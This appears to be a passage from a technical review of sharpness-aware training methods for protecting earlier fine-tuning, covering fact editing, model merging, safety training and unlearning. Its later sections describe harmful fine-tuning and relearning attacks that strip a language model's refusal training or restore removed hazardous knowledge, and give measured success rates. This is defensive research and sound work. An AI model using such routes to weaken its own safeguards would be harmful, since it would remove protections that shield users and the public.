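Geetika, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms*, compared forgetting across optimisers at equal learning, which the Llama2 study did not do. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) and Pythia-70M for 64 steps on code, maths, text about music, or chat. They tried 11 learning rates for each optimiser and kept only the runs that reached a common loss on the new data. From these, they reported the run with the lowest loss on the educational web pages used in the preceding stage of pretraining. The table shows how much that loss rose, averaged over the four new datasets.

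| Optimiser | GPT-2 small | Pythia-70M |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.125 | 0.152 |
| Gradient descent with SAM | 0.125 | 0.158 |
| Muon | 0.265 | 0.596 |
| Muon with SAM | 0.235 | 0.591 |
| Muon with noise-only SAM | 0.221 | 0.591 |
| AdamW | 0.162 | 0.283 |

Muon adjusts each weight matrix's update so that it is about equally large in all the directions it covers. The noise-only version of SAM chooses its uphill direction much as FLAD does. With gradient descent, SAM made no difference to forgetting. With Muon it helped GPT-2 small but had almost no effect on Pythia. Nearly all the benefit on GPT-2 came from the code dataset, and on maths the ordinary version of SAM forgot slightly more than Muon alone. The choice of base optimiser mattered more, since AdamW forgot less than every version of Muon. (Gradient descent started from clearly weaker models, so its low figures aren't comparable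 with AdamW's.)

Geetika and colleagues did not report fine-tuning with SAM on AdamW, the combination that Li and colleagues used. They also describe the starting model inconsistently. The text describes a single model pretrained with AdamW, but the table captions describe models pretrained with each optimiser, and the losses before fine-tuning differ between optimisers. The benefit on GPT-2 could therefore come from SAM in pretraining, in fine-tuning or in both.

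SAM did much better in *Flatness Preserves Instruction Following in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026). These models control a robot using camera images and a written instruction. After fine-tuning, they may ignore the instruction and do what is usually done in that scene. Fine-tuning with SAM on the same data raised success rates on three benchmarks by 16, 13.7 and 28.7 percentage points. A smaller learning rate, weight decay and averaging the weights over training also improved instruction following, but SAM had the highest accuracy on instructions that conflict with the familiar scene.

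This is good evidence that SAM can help in fine-tuning, and the comparison with simpler remedies strengthens it. However, a robot could pass these tests either because it kept its earlier language abilities or because SAM stopped it from learning a misleading shortcut in the new data. Only the first is protection against forgetting. Testing language abilities unrelated to the robot tasks would help to distinguish the two explanations.

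## Conflicts between updates: repeated fact edits and merged models

Facts change, so a developer may want to correct a deployed model many times. Each correction is a small round of fine-tuning that can damage earlier ones. SAM is more likely to help here than in the instruction-tuning trials, because a developer who makes every correction can use SAM from the first one. The loss on the first batch of facts may then already be flat, as the Taylor argument requires, when the second batch moves the weights.

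Nguyen and colleagues designed CoRSA for this purpose. It trains one LoRA adapter on a batch of facts, then keeps training the same adapter on later batches.

### When an edited fact survives later edits

For a question x with a new answer y⁺ and an outdated answer y⁻, the margin is

m = log P(y⁺ | x) − log P(y⁻ | x)

The model prefers the new answer when m is positive. If it gives the new answer a probability of 0.80 and the old one 0.04, m is log 20, or 3.00. Let γ be the margin at the end of an update, and Δ the displacement of the adapter's weights in later updates. A second-order expansion gives

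margin after later updates = γ + ∇m·Δ + ½ΔᵀMΔ

where M is the Hessian of m at some point between the old and new weights. If no curvature of m along the way is larger in size than κ, the last term can't be lower than −(κ/2)|Δ|². The model therefore keeps the new answer if

γ > −∇m·Δ + (κ/2)|Δ|²

As an example, suppose later updates move the adapter by a distance of 0.5.

| Case | γ | Slope term, −∇m·Δ | κ | Curvature term | Sum of both terms | Certain to keep the new answer |
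|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 3.00 | 1.00 | 20 | 2.50 | 3.50 | No |
| Half the curvature | 3.00 | 1.00 | 10 | 1.25 | 2.25 | Yes |
| Wider margin | 4.55 | 1.00 | 20 | 2.50 | 3.50 | Yes |
| Half the curvature, worse direction | 3.00 | 2.50 | 10 | 1.25 | 3.75 | No |

The wider margin corresponds to probabilities of 0.95 and 0.01. A "no" means that the model could lose the new answer, not that it will, because the condition assumes the worst possible curvature.

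SAM does not control the slope term, which can stay large after training because training reduces the slope of the loss rather than the slope of the margin. Suppose the adapter has one weight φ, the margin is m = 4φ, and the loss is log(1 + e^(−m)). At φ = 1.5 the margin is 6, the loss is 0.0025 and its slope is only −0.01, so training has nearly finished. But the margin still has a slope of 4, and a later update that lowers φ by 1.5 brings the margin down to zero. The margin has no curvature here, so reducing curvature can't prevent this drop.

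Without the slope term in the training objective, two goals remain: a large γ and a small κ. SAM also affects κ only indirectly, because it flattens the training loss, not the margin. Part of that loss depends on the margin, so the loss Hessian contains both the margin's curvature and the square of its slope. But the factors multiplying these terms shrink as the margin becomes very large, so a flat loss gives less information about the margin of a well-learned fact.

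### One remedy for each kind of conflict

CoRSA has three parts, which address the three kinds of conflict set out at the start. DPO deals with knowledge conflict. When Nguyen and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on new facts with SFT alone, the new answers became likely, but many old answers stayed likely. CoRSA therefore adds a DPO loss that treats the new answer as preferred and the old one as rejected, which directly widens the margin between them. The SFT and DPO losses have equal weight.

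The gradients of the two losses can conflict. CoRSA handles this with PCGrad, which Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*. They regard conflict as harmful when one gradient is also much larger than the other and the curvature is high. A step then tends to help the dominant objective less than its gradient suggests, and to harm the other more. They don't regard conflict alone as harmful, because the sum of two opposing gradients is still the right direction for the total loss.

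If two gradients g₁ and g₂ have a negative inner product, PCGrad removes from each the component that opposes the other:

g₁ ← g₁ − (g₁·g₂ / |g₂|²) g₂

and likewise for g₂, using the original g₁. Suppose g₁ is (3, 1) and g₂ is (−1, 1), so their inner product is −2. The corrected gradients are (2, 2) and (−0.4, 1.2), which add up to (1.6, 3.2). The plain sum is (2, 2). A small step against the plain sum lowers the first loss but leaves the second unchanged, because (2, 2) is at right angles to g₂. A step against the PCGrad sum lowers both.

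SAM computes gradients at two points, and CoRSA applies PCGrad at each of them.

1. Compute the SFT and DPO gradients at the current adapter weights, correct them with PCGrad and add them.
2. Move the adapter a distance ρ = 0.05 in the direction of that sum.
3. Compute both gradients again at the new point, correct them and add them.
4. Return to the original weights and step against the second sum.

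Without the first correction, a dominant loss could determine the uphill direction, so SAM would mostly measure the sharpness of that loss. With only the first correction, the final step could still harm one of the objectives. In the training runs, SAM without PCGrad made the probabilities of both answers oscillate, and adding PCGrad sped up convergence.

The correction also changes what SAM optimises, because the uphill direction is no longer the steepest one for the total loss. In the example, moving along (1.6, 3.2) instead of (2, 2) raises the linear estimate of the total loss about 5% less. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) objects more generally that PCGrad has no clear objective at each step, which makes its convergence hard to analyse. The main convergence theorem of Yu and colleagues assumes two convex losses. CoRSA's losses are not convex, but Yu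 and colleagues also analyse the non-convex case.

PCGrad can't directly protect old facts from later updates, because it compares only the gradients available in the current step. CoRSA relies on SAM and the wide margin to limit that interference.

### Results on facts and code

Nguyen and colleagues tested CoRSA on three sets of fact edits. CounterFact contains deliberately false statements, such as one that moves Mount Murphy from Antarctica to Africa. ZsRE consists of questions and answers. MQuAKE tests whether the model can reason from an edit. After an edit makes the actress Valerie Hobson a citizen of Croatia, for example, the model should be able to name her country's head of state.

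The comparison included LoRA with SFT alone, MEMIT (which writes facts directly into selected weight matrices) and F-Learning (which removes the old facts before training on the new ones). All the methods usually answered the training prompts correctly, so the main test used paraphrases and related questions. The table shows accuracy after a single update.

| Method | CounterFact, Llama 3.1-8B | ZsRE, Llama 3.1-8B | MQuAKE, Llama 3.1-8B | CounterFact, Qwen3-4B | ZsRE, Qwen3-4B | MQuAKE, Qwen3-4B |
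|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 49.3 | 70.4 | 91.0 | 25.3 | 69.0 | 47.5 |
| MEMIT | 47.0 | 71.0 | 90.8 | 27.0 | 69.1 | 53.0 |
| F-Learning | 51.9 | 71.3 | 95.2 | 28.7 | 70.0 | 58.7 |
| CoRSA | 66.3 | 72.6 | 96.5 | 39.7 | 72.1 | 67.2 |

The gains are large on CounterFact but small on ZsRE. CoRSA did not protect general knowledge noticeably better than plain LoRA. Both kept MMLU within about 1.4 points of the original model's score in every case, while MEMIT and F-Learning often lowered it by ten points or more.

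Nguyen and colleagues ran two further experiments on forgetting. In one, they trained an adapter on CounterFact and then on MQuAKE. In the other, they updated models three times in succession using AToKe, a set of facts that change repeatedly, such as a footballer's club. They then measured forgetting on facts that these updates should not have changed.

| Method | New facts learned, CounterFact then MQuAKE | Forgetting | New facts learned, AToKe | Forgetting |
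|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, Llama 3.1-8B | 87.4 | 35.7 | 97.5 | 55.3 |
| F-Learning, Llama 3.1-8B | 90.4 | 29.1 | 95.1 | 46.13 |
| CoRSA, Llama 3.1-8B | 90.9 | 23.6 | 98.0 | 27.46 |
| LoRA, Qwen3-4B | 44.9 | 20.7 | 91.6 | 53.4 |
| F-Learning, Qwen3-4B | 49.0 | 25.4 | 87.6 | 37.3 |
| CoRSA, Qwen3-4B | 54.8 | 14.1 | 91.2 | 21.2 |

CoRSA forgot the least in every case, and it learned the new facts about as well as the best alternative, or better. This improves on the Llama2 instruction-tuning experiment, where the model trained with SAM may have forgotten less because it learned less. Forgetting rose for every method as the updates included more facts, which fits the idea that moving the weights further does more damage.

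Nguyen and colleagues also measured how often the old answer came back, which is what the margin condition is about. In the experiment with CounterFact and MQuAKE, later training on Llama reactivated the outdated answer in 11.5% of cases with LoRA and 3.7% with CoRSA. On Qwen, the figures were 17.1% and 7.7%. However, they report no measurements of κ, the slope of the margin or the length of Δ, so the results don't show which term in the condition changed.

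CodeUpdateArena tests edits to program libraries, such as a new argument for a sorting function. The model has to write programs that use the changed function. Qwen3-4B passed 20.4% of these tests on its first attempt with CoRSA, compared with 17.7% with LoRA and 17.3% with F-Learning. With five attempts, it passed 34.5% with CoRSA and 29.1% with F-Learning. All three methods reduced general programming ability. On HumanEval, the original model solved 62.8% of problems, the CoRSA model 59.2% and the LoRA model 58.5%. The CoRSA and LoRA results differ by one problem. This experiment had only one round of updates, so it doesn't test whether CoRSA protects an update from later ones.

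### How much of the gain comes from SAM

Nguyen and colleagues removed each part of CoRSA in turn and measured accuracy on paraphrases and related questions after a single update. The table shows results averaged over CounterFact and MQuAKE.

| Version | Llama 3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA with SFT | 70.1 | 36.4 |
| CoRSA without SAM | 72.5 | 38.2 |
| CoRSA without DPO | 78.3 | 42.0 |
| CoRSA without PCGrad | 79.7 | 45.2 |
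| Full CoRSA | 81.4 | 53.4 |

Removing SAM caused the largest drop, eliminating 8.9 of the 11.3 points that CoRSA gains over LoRA on Llama and 15.2 of the 17.1 points on Qwen. Without DPO, there is only one loss, so PCGrad has nothing to correct and the method becomes ordinary SFT with SAM. This combination gained 8.2 points on Llama but only 5.6 on Qwen, where much of the benefit came from using all three parts together.

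SAM clearly helped these models apply new facts to new wordings, but the ablation did not measure forgetting, so the lower forgetting on AToKe could be due more to the wide margin that DPO creates. Running CoRSA without SAM through the same three updates would settle this.

The comparison with LoRA also has a weakness common to LoRA studies, because Nguyen and colleagues chose ρ on a development set but used one learning rate for all the fact edits. A CoRSA step on CounterFact took about 3.1 seconds, compared with 1.3 for LoRA, so a developer could have tried two learning rates for LoRA in the time CoRSA took.

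### Ten thousand edits without SAM

*Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation* (Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues, 2025) attributes the damage from repeated edits to overfitting and growing weights. It studies MEMIT and related methods, which don't train the weights by gradient descent. These methods use two stages to teach a model, for example, that the capital of Malaysia is Singapore.

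1. Gradient descent finds an internal signal that would make the model answer "Singapore" when it reads "Malaysia". The weights don't change.
2. A formula changes selected weight matrices so that they produce this signal for Malaysia, while changing their output for other inputs as little as possible.

The first stage tends to overfit. Llama 3-8B assigned an average probability of 0.49 to facts it had learned in pretraining, 0.77 to facts edited in with MEMIT, and 0.99 to facts edited in with EMMET, a related method. Gupta and colleagues stopped the search as soon as the new answer became the most likely one in all the contexts used for the edit. This lowered the averages to 0.41 for MEMIT and 0.61 for EMMET, and cut the time per edit by more than half.

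The second stage makes the edited matrices grow. After 10,000 edits with MEMIT, their norms, a measure of overall size, were more than ten times their original values. A transformer adds up the outputs of its layers, so layers with very large outputs outweigh the rest. The edited layers came to account for about 85% of the total size of these outputs. Gupta and colleagues call this "importance hacking", because the edits succeed by overriding information from other parts of the model. They countered it by penalising the size of the change to each matrix.

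ENCORE combines early stopping with the penalty. The table shows results for Llama 3-8B after 10,000 edits in batches of 100. An edit counts as successful if the model assigns a higher probability to the new answer than to the old one, meaning the margin is positive.

| Method | Edited prompts | Paraphrases | Neighbouring facts left intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 49.7 | 49.3 | 51.3 |
| MEMIT with early stopping | 65.8 | 57.6 | 50.3 |
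| MEMIT with the penalty | 85.7 | 77.1 | 58.5 |
| ENCORE | 88.8 | 78.2 | 60.1 |

With ENCORE, the average score on six general tests stayed close to the unedited model's throughout, which is strong evidence that a long series of edits need not ruin a model even without SAM. *Energy-Regularized Sequential Model Editing on Hyperspheres* (2025), which also does not use SAM, links failed edits to fluctuations in hyperspherical energy, a measure of how the directions of the neurons' weights are distributed. It reports better editing when a regulariser keeps this energy stable.

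Gupta and colleagues' results are consistent with the margin condition. Their penalty limits the displacement, while SAM aims to reduce the damage done by a displacement of a given length. But their results complicate the advice to make margins wide. Pushing a new answer's probability close to 1 widens its margin but can require a larger change to the weights, which puts every earlier fact at risk. With MEMIT, stopping early lowered the probability of new facts and still raised the share of edits that held at the end.

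No experiment here compares ENCORE with CoRSA. Nguyen and colleagues tested CoRSA against ordinary MEMIT, without ENCORE's penalty or early stopping, so CoRSA's lead over MEMIT probably overstates its advantage over newer editing methods. They also tested only two or three rounds of updates, compared with 100 batches for ENCORE. Gupta and colleagues found that norms grow in MEMIT and similar methods, but an adapter trained by gradient descent may not have the same problem.

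### Models trained separately and then merged

Developers can also train updates separately and merge them afterwards. Nguyen and colleagues trained one adapter on CounterFact and another on MQuAKE, then merged them by adding their weights. Adapters trained with CoRSA forgot less of both datasets than adapters trained with the other methods.

For full models, the usual method is task arithmetic. The developer fine-tunes several copies of a base model θ₀, each on one task. The change that fine-tuning makes to copy t is its task vector τₜ, and the merged model is

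θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂ + …

where the coefficients α set how much of each change to keep. For the copy trained on task 1, merging is a displacement of

Δ = (α₁ − 1)τ₁ + α₂τ₂ + α₃τ₃ + …

The first term shrinks the copy's own update, and the others add the updates from other tasks. With eight orthogonal task vectors of equal length and every α at 0.3, the displacement is about 1.06 times as long as the original fine-tuning update. Shrinking the copy's own update accounts for 44% of the displacement's squared length.

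*Mitigating Parameter Interference in Model Merging via Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning* (Lee, Jung and Baik, 2025) replaces this displacement with SAM's uphill step. Each copy should have a low loss at the merged weights, but its developer doesn't know the other task vectors and so can't compute the displacement. The paper uses the adaptive version of SAM (ASAM), which scales each weight's change by the weight's size. Every copy trains with ASAM before merging, so the timing fits the Taylor argument.

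They also derived a bound on how far the loss partway between two fine-tuned models can depart from a straight line between their losses. The bound is smaller when the largest Hessian eigenvalues are smaller. But a developer needs the merged model's loss to be low, whether or not it is close to that line. Suppose one task's loss is ½ax², with one model at x = 0 and the other at x = 1. For a = 100, the loss halfway between them is 12.5, well below the 25 on the straight line. For a = 10, the loss is 1.25 and the line is at 2.5. The flatter loss is closer to the line, but it is better because the merged model's loss is lower.

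The main experiments merged eight copies of CLIP, each fine-tuned on a different image dataset. ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 are two versions of its image encoder. TIES is a merging method that drops small changes and uses the majority sign where the signs of the changes differ. The table shows the merged model's average accuracy without ASAM, then with it.

| Merging method | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
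| Plain average | 65.7 → 66.8 | 71.6 → 71.8 |
| Task arithmetic, best α | 68.2 → 69.5 | 73.4 → 76.8 |
| TIES | 74.6 → 75.5 | 77.9 → 80.1 |
| Task arithmetic, α fixed at 0.4 | 46.3 → 57.3 | 46.9 → 71.4 |

ASAM made the individual copies slightly better and narrowed the gap between them and the merged model. It helped most when the coefficient α was poorly chosen. Choosing α on validation data recovered most of the same accuracy without extra training, and ASAM then added 1.2 to 3.4 points.

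Lee and colleagues (a different team from the one that compared LoRA variants) also combined ASAM with two fine-tuning methods designed for merging. Across all 18 combinations of fine-tuning method, merging method and encoder, ASAM raised accuracy in 14 and lowered it in four. Three of the four losses came with TIES, the largest being 3.1 points.

Some other methods that aim for flat minima did worse than ordinary training. With ViT-B/32 and the best α, random weight perturbation scored 62.5 and a SAM variant called SAGM scored 64.4, compared with 68.2 for ordinary training. Averaging the weights during training did slightly better than ordinary training, at 68.6. If flatness in general made models merge well, random weight perturbation and SAGM should have helped too, unless they failed to find flat minima.

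The same study's evidence from language tasks is weak. Lee and colleagues merged four copies of Flan-T5-base, a small instruction-tuned model, each trained on a different two-choice GLUE task. ASAM raised the merged model's average accuracy from 46.5% to 51.5%, but accuracy was still below 50% on three of the four tasks, and on sentiment classification it fell from 64.1% to 45.3%. The paper also overstates the improvement relative to the individual copies, reporting an average of 75.47% of their accuracy when the four figures in the same row average 65.4%.

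In *SMAT*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide a better test on language models. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2-1B and Llama 3.1-8B on seven tasks each, with three random seeds, and averaged the results over five merging methods.

| Training | Merged score, 1B | Training time | Merged score, 8B | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 42.0 | 1.00 | 56.0 | 1.00 |
| ASAM | 44.0 | 2.87 | 57.0 | 2.68 |
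| SMAT | 45.8 | 1.02 | 58.5 | 1.01 |

ASAM's gains of 2.0 and 1.1 points are similar to those on CLIP, but training took nearly three times as long. A difference in software affects ASAM's timings, so the true overhead may be smaller. With plain averaging, ASAM lowered the 1B model's score from 39.9 to 38.1.

SMAT simulates the merge directly. At every fourth step, it multiplies the model's update so far by a random number between 0.2 and 1, removes a random half of the changes in the main weight matrices and doubles the rest, and adds random noise to all the trained weights. It then computes the gradient at that point, which takes no more passes through the network than an ordinary step. Omitting the noise lowered the 1B model's score by 2.1 points, omitting the scaling lowered it by 1.3, and keeping all the changes instead of removing half lowered it by 1.1. The scaling simulates how merging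 shrinks the model's own update, an effect that SAM's uphill step has no particular reason to resemble. When a developer knows roughly how the weights will change later, simulating that change appears to work better than preparing for a generic worst case.

SMAT lowers the larger model's scores before merging. The 8B models averaged 61.2 on their own tasks, compared with 62.9 after ordinary training, so SMAT suits developers who definitely intend to merge.

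Ordinary training settings also affect merging. Zhang, Theus and colleagues (2025), in *How does the optimizer implicitly bias the model merging loss landscape?*, found that the success of merging two image networks depended on a single measure of training noise: the learning rate divided by the product of batch size and one minus momentum. Merging worked best when this noise was moderately high and failed when it was too high. On CIFAR-100, merging networks trained at a learning rate of 0.2 improved accuracy by 1.2 points, compared with 0.2 points at a learning rate of 0.01, although the single networks were about equally accurate. A higher learning rate also made CLIP models trained on different tasks easier to merge.

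Gu and colleagues used the same learning rate and batch size for every method on a given model, so their results don't show whether a better learning rate would let ordinary training match ASAM, which takes more than twice as long.

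## Keeping safety training and unlearning in place through later fine-tuning

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and customers or other developers then fine-tune those models on their own data, which can make them less likely to refuse. This is interference between successive updates, with safety training as the earlier one. Whoever runs the safety training can use SAM during it, as the Taylor argument requires, but can't control how far or in what direction later fine-tuning moves the weights. Someone who wants harmful answers will deliberately choose a direction that weakens the safety training.

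In *Booster*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) measured how much harmful examples in fine-tuning data weaken the safety training of Llama2-7B. They trained the model to give safe answers to harmful requests, then fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples of sentiment classification. The model gave harmful answers to 1.3% of harmful test requests when all the examples were harmless, 33.7% when 10% of them were harmful, and 61.7% when 20% were.

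Harmless data did much more damage in another experiment. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, fine-tuned three safety-trained models on general instructions, maths, medical questions and reading comprehension in turn. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct complied with 2.1% of harmful requests before this fine-tuning and an average of 36.7% over the four stages. The learning rate was ten times as high as in the sentiment experiment. Unlike sentiment classification, general instructions also teach a model to do what users ask. Either difference could explain the conflicting results.

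### Vaccine: perturbing internal signals

Huang, Hu and Liu (2024), in *Vaccine*, noticed that fine-tuning on partly harmful data changed the model's internal signals for the safety examples. If fine-tuning changes a weight matrix by ΔW, the matrix's output for an input x changes by ΔWx. Vaccine simulates this during safety training by adding a change εₗ to the output of each layer l:

εₗ = ρgₗ / |g|

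Here gₗ is the gradient of the safety loss with respect to that layer's output, and |g| is the length of the gradients for all layers taken together. Vaccine then computes the weight gradient with these changes in place and uses it to update the weights.

Vaccine uses the same formula as SAM but perturbs the signals that pass between layers instead of the weights. It can change the signal for each token separately, while SAM has to find one change to the weights for a whole batch. Like SAM, Vaccine roughly doubled the time per step on Llama2-7B, but it added only about 0.1 gigabytes of memory. *Targeted Vaccine* (2024) nevertheless treats memory as Vaccine's weak point and perturbs only selected layers.

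The table shows the percentage of harmful answers after fine-tuning on 1,000 sentiment examples.

| Harmful share of the examples | Ordinary safety training | Vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 48.6 | 42.4 |
| 5% | 52.6 | 42.8 |
| 10% | 55.2 | 48.2 |
| 20% | 60.0 | 56.6 |

Vaccine does better in every row, but much of its lead was already there when the fine-tuning data were harmless. From there, making 5% of the data harmful raised the rate of harmful answers by 4.0 points after ordinary safety training and by only 0.4 with Vaccine. At 20%, the increases were 11.4 and 14.2 points respectively, so Vaccine no longer limited the rise. The safety training was also poor to begin with, since a model without any gave harmful answers only 34.2% of the time after fine-tuning on the harmless examples.

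### Booster: limiting a simulated harmful step

Booster uses a second dataset, in which harmful requests have harmful answers. Let f be the loss on the safe answers and h the loss on the harmful ones. During safety training, Booster minimises

f(θ) + λ[ h(θ) − h(θ′) ], where θ′ = θ − α∇h/|∇h|

The point θ′ is where the weights would be after one harmful fine-tuning step of length α. The bracket is how much that step lowers the harmful loss, so the method is designed to find weights from which harmful training lowers that loss slowly. Each update needs three gradients: one of f, one of h at the current weights, and one of h at θ′.

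Booster perturbs the weights, as SAM does, but it moves them downhill on the harmful loss h, while SAM moves them uphill on the loss L it is minimising. To second order, SAM minimises L + ρ|∇L| + ½ρ²κ, where κ is the curvature along the gradient. Booster penalises the drop in h from its simulated step, which to the same order is α|∇h| − ½α²κ. Both methods penalise a steep slope, but higher curvature increases SAM's objective and reduces Booster's. With a slope of 4 and α = 0.1, for example, the simulated step lowers the harmful loss by 0.3 if the curvature is 20, but by only 0.2 if it is 40. Booster therefore isn't a way of finding flat minima, even though its first-order term resembles SAM's.

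In the next table, 10% of the fine-tuning examples were harmful and the total number varied. The figures are percentages of harmful answers.

| Fine-tuning examples | Ordinary safety training | Vaccine | Booster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 13.6 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| 1,000 | 33.7 | 28.3 | 8.3 |
| 1,500 | 63.9 | 53.6 | 20.1 |
| 2,000 | 74.0 | 66.7 | 33.6 |
| 2,500 | 75.3 | 73.8 | 50.9 |

Booster delayed the damage much longer than Vaccine, but by the last row half of the answers with Booster were harmful. One would expect this if a defence controls the loss near the starting weights and longer training moves the weights out of that region. Booster's advantage also depended on the later task. After fine-tuning on general instructions, 36.7% of answers were harmful with Booster, compared with 40.7% with ordinary safety training.

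The method needs some harmful data, though 50 examples were enough in one test. It also needs careful tuning, since increasing λ from 20 to 100 raised the share of harmful answers from 5.2% to 77.2%. Safety training took 1.86 hours instead of 0.54, but a developer only has to do it once, however many customers fine-tune the model. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers have broken two related defences with different attacks. Neither Vaccine's main comparison nor Booster's includes ordinary SAM on the weights, so they don't show whether the more specialised perturbations work better than SAM.

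### SAM for unlearning

Unlearning means training a model to lose particular knowledge, such as dangerous or copyrighted material, while keeping the rest. A short round of training on a little of the removed material can bring much of it back. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, used SAM to make this harder. Their objective is

minimise over θ: max F(θ + δ) + λR(θ), with the maximum over |δ| ≤ ρ

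F is the forget loss, which is low when the model has lost the unwanted knowledge, and R is the ordinary loss on data it should retain. SAM applies only to F. Its uphill step goes to nearby weights where some of the unwanted knowledge has returned, and the update then works to remove it there too.

The main forget loss was negative preference optimisation (NPO), a version of DPO that uses only rejected answers. Fan and colleagues tested it on the biology part of WMDP, a multiple-choice test used as a proxy measure of hazardous knowledge. They compared SAM with four other ways of smoothing the forget loss. Random smoothing averages over random weight changes, and weight averaging combines several checkpoints. The other two methods penalise the gradient's length and its change over a short step, respectively. In the table, lower WMDP accuracy means less knowledge came back.

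| Method | Before retraining | Light retraining | Retraining on more data | More passes over the same data | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 26 | 43 | 63 | 63 | 44 |
| With SAM | 26 | 30 | 55 | 41 | 42 |
| With random smoothing | 26 | 35 | 59 | 58 | 41 |
| With a curvature penalty | 25 | 38 | 57 | 48 | 43 |
| With a gradient penalty | 27 | 39 | 57 | 57 | 45 |
| With weight averaging | 26 | 31 | 60 | 57 | 46 |

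Accuracy on the removed knowledge rose by 17 points after light retraining without SAM and by 4 with it. With more retraining data, it rose by 37 points without SAM and 29 with it, so SAM prevented only about a fifth of the recovery. SAM was much more effective against extra passes over the same few examples. All four alternatives also helped, which supports the idea that smoothness matters, but none worked as well as SAM against repeated passes. SAM also gave better protection when the retraining data were news articles, maths or film reviews unrelated to the removed knowledge.

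SAM's benefit depended on the unlearning method. With RMU, which changes only three of the model's 32 layers, accuracy returned to 64% after the repeated passes, and adding SAM lowered this only to 59%. Retraining can change every layer, and RMU became more robust when SAM perturbed seven layers instead of three. NPO with SAM resisted retraining best, but it lost much more general knowledge, scoring 42% on MMLU against RMU's 57%.

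SAM made less difference on MUSE, a test of forgetting copyrighted text. On news articles, the score for word-for-word recall was 58.3 before unlearning and zero afterwards. Retraining brought it back to 56.6 without SAM and 51.5 with it. On the Harry Potter books, the score was originally 99.6 and returned to 67.5 without SAM and 58.4 with it. A SAM radius of 0.01 worked best. A radius of 0.1 reduced word-for-word recall further, to 53.0, but the score for knowledge the model should have kept also fell, from 34.7 to 23.9.

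Models trained with SAM also resisted adversarial prompts, which don't change the weights, so flatness in weight space may not be the only reason SAM helps. *Beyond Superficial Unlearning* (2026) has since applied SAM to models that handle images as well as text, to keep removed hallucinations from returning under later training.

### SAM in preference training

Preference training can itself have unwanted side effects. DPO pushes down the probability of rejected answers, and much of the probability this frees can go to whatever the model already thought most likely. The preferred answer may then become less likely too. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, studied this in a simple classifier with fixed input features. They broke the prediction error into components along the directions of curvature.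 One step multiplies the component with curvature λ by about

1 − ημ(λ + rλ²)

where μ is the squared length of the features and r is SAM's radius after rescaling. Pushing an answer down corresponds to a negative η. With ημ = −0.1 and λ = 0.5, gradient descent multiplies the error by 1.05. SAM with r = 0.4 makes it grow faster, by 1.06, while r = −0.4 slows the growth to 1.04. The wrong sign therefore makes the problem worse. Standard DPO software avoids this by keeping η positive and reversing the sign of the rejected answer's loss, which also reverses SAM's step. An ordinary positive radius then has the right effect.

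Their method, logits-SAM, perturbs only the output layer, which holds 1.8% of the trainable weights in Mistral-7B. It adds 2–3% to training time. The first four rows below show win rates against other answers, as judged by a language model.

| Test | DPO | DPO with logits-SAM |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, Pythia-2.8B | 70.5 | 72.3 |
| Summaries, Pythia-2.8B | 84.2 | 89.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length, Mistral-7B | 13.1 | 13.9 |
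| Arena-Hard, Mistral-7B | 19.0 | 23.1 |
| Refusals of harmful requests, Gemma-2B-IT | 70.8 | 75.4 |

The refusal rates are consistent with a test set of 65 requests, so the SAM model refused only three more than the DPO model. Filtering out troublesome training pairs gave a refusal rate of 78.5%, and combining this with SAM gave 87.7%, a more convincing gain. The radius mattered a good deal, and on dialogue only one of four values improved the win rate against the pre-DPO model. Luo and colleagues found an 11% lower Hessian trace with SAM on Mistral-7B, but they did not fine-tune the models again to see whether the preferences lasted.

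Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control*, argue that flattening the loss with respect to every weight constrains the model too much. Their method, ShaPO, trains a simple classifier to separate safe from unsafe answers using the model's internal signals. It then perturbs only the 1% of neurons that best match the classifier's direction, but still updates all the weights. In their measurements, fewer than 0.5% of neurons accounted for over 80% of the worst-case rise in the safety loss.

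They report better safety on unfamiliar requests and with mislabelled preference data. They also estimate how far the weights can move before the safety loss exceeds a threshold τ:

distance ≈ √( 2(τ − L) / λ )

where λ is the largest curvature within the selected weights. Cutting λ to a quarter doubles the distance. But the estimate covers only moves within the selected weights, and later fine-tuning can change the others too.

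Luo and colleagues cite 2025 work by Lee and Yoon that applies SAM to proximal policy optimisation, a common reinforcement learning method. The aim there is to make the trained model more robust to changes in rewards and actions, rather than to preserve earlier training.

### Protecting earlier training without flattening

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, tackle the opposite problem, in which safety training damages general ability. Their method, OGPSA, computes gradients on a few hundred examples of helpful and truthful answers. It turns these into perpendicular unit vectors u₁, u₂ and so on, and removes the safety gradient's component along each one:

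g ← g − Σ (g·uⱼ)uⱼ

Unlike PCGrad, the method removes the component even when the gradients agree, so to first order the update leaves the loss on the helpful and truthful examples unchanged. It does not account for curvature, so the directions must be updated regularly as the weights move. In a DPO test, recomputing them every five steps gave 3.4% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, compared with 1.5% when the directions stayed fixed.

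The next table covers safety training by SFT followed by DPO. StrongReject measures resistance to harmful requests.

| Model and test | Before | Ordinary safety training | With OGPSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, StrongReject | 44.8 | 95.5 | 97.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, IFEval | 64.3 | 51.9 | 64.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SimpleQA | 3.3 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
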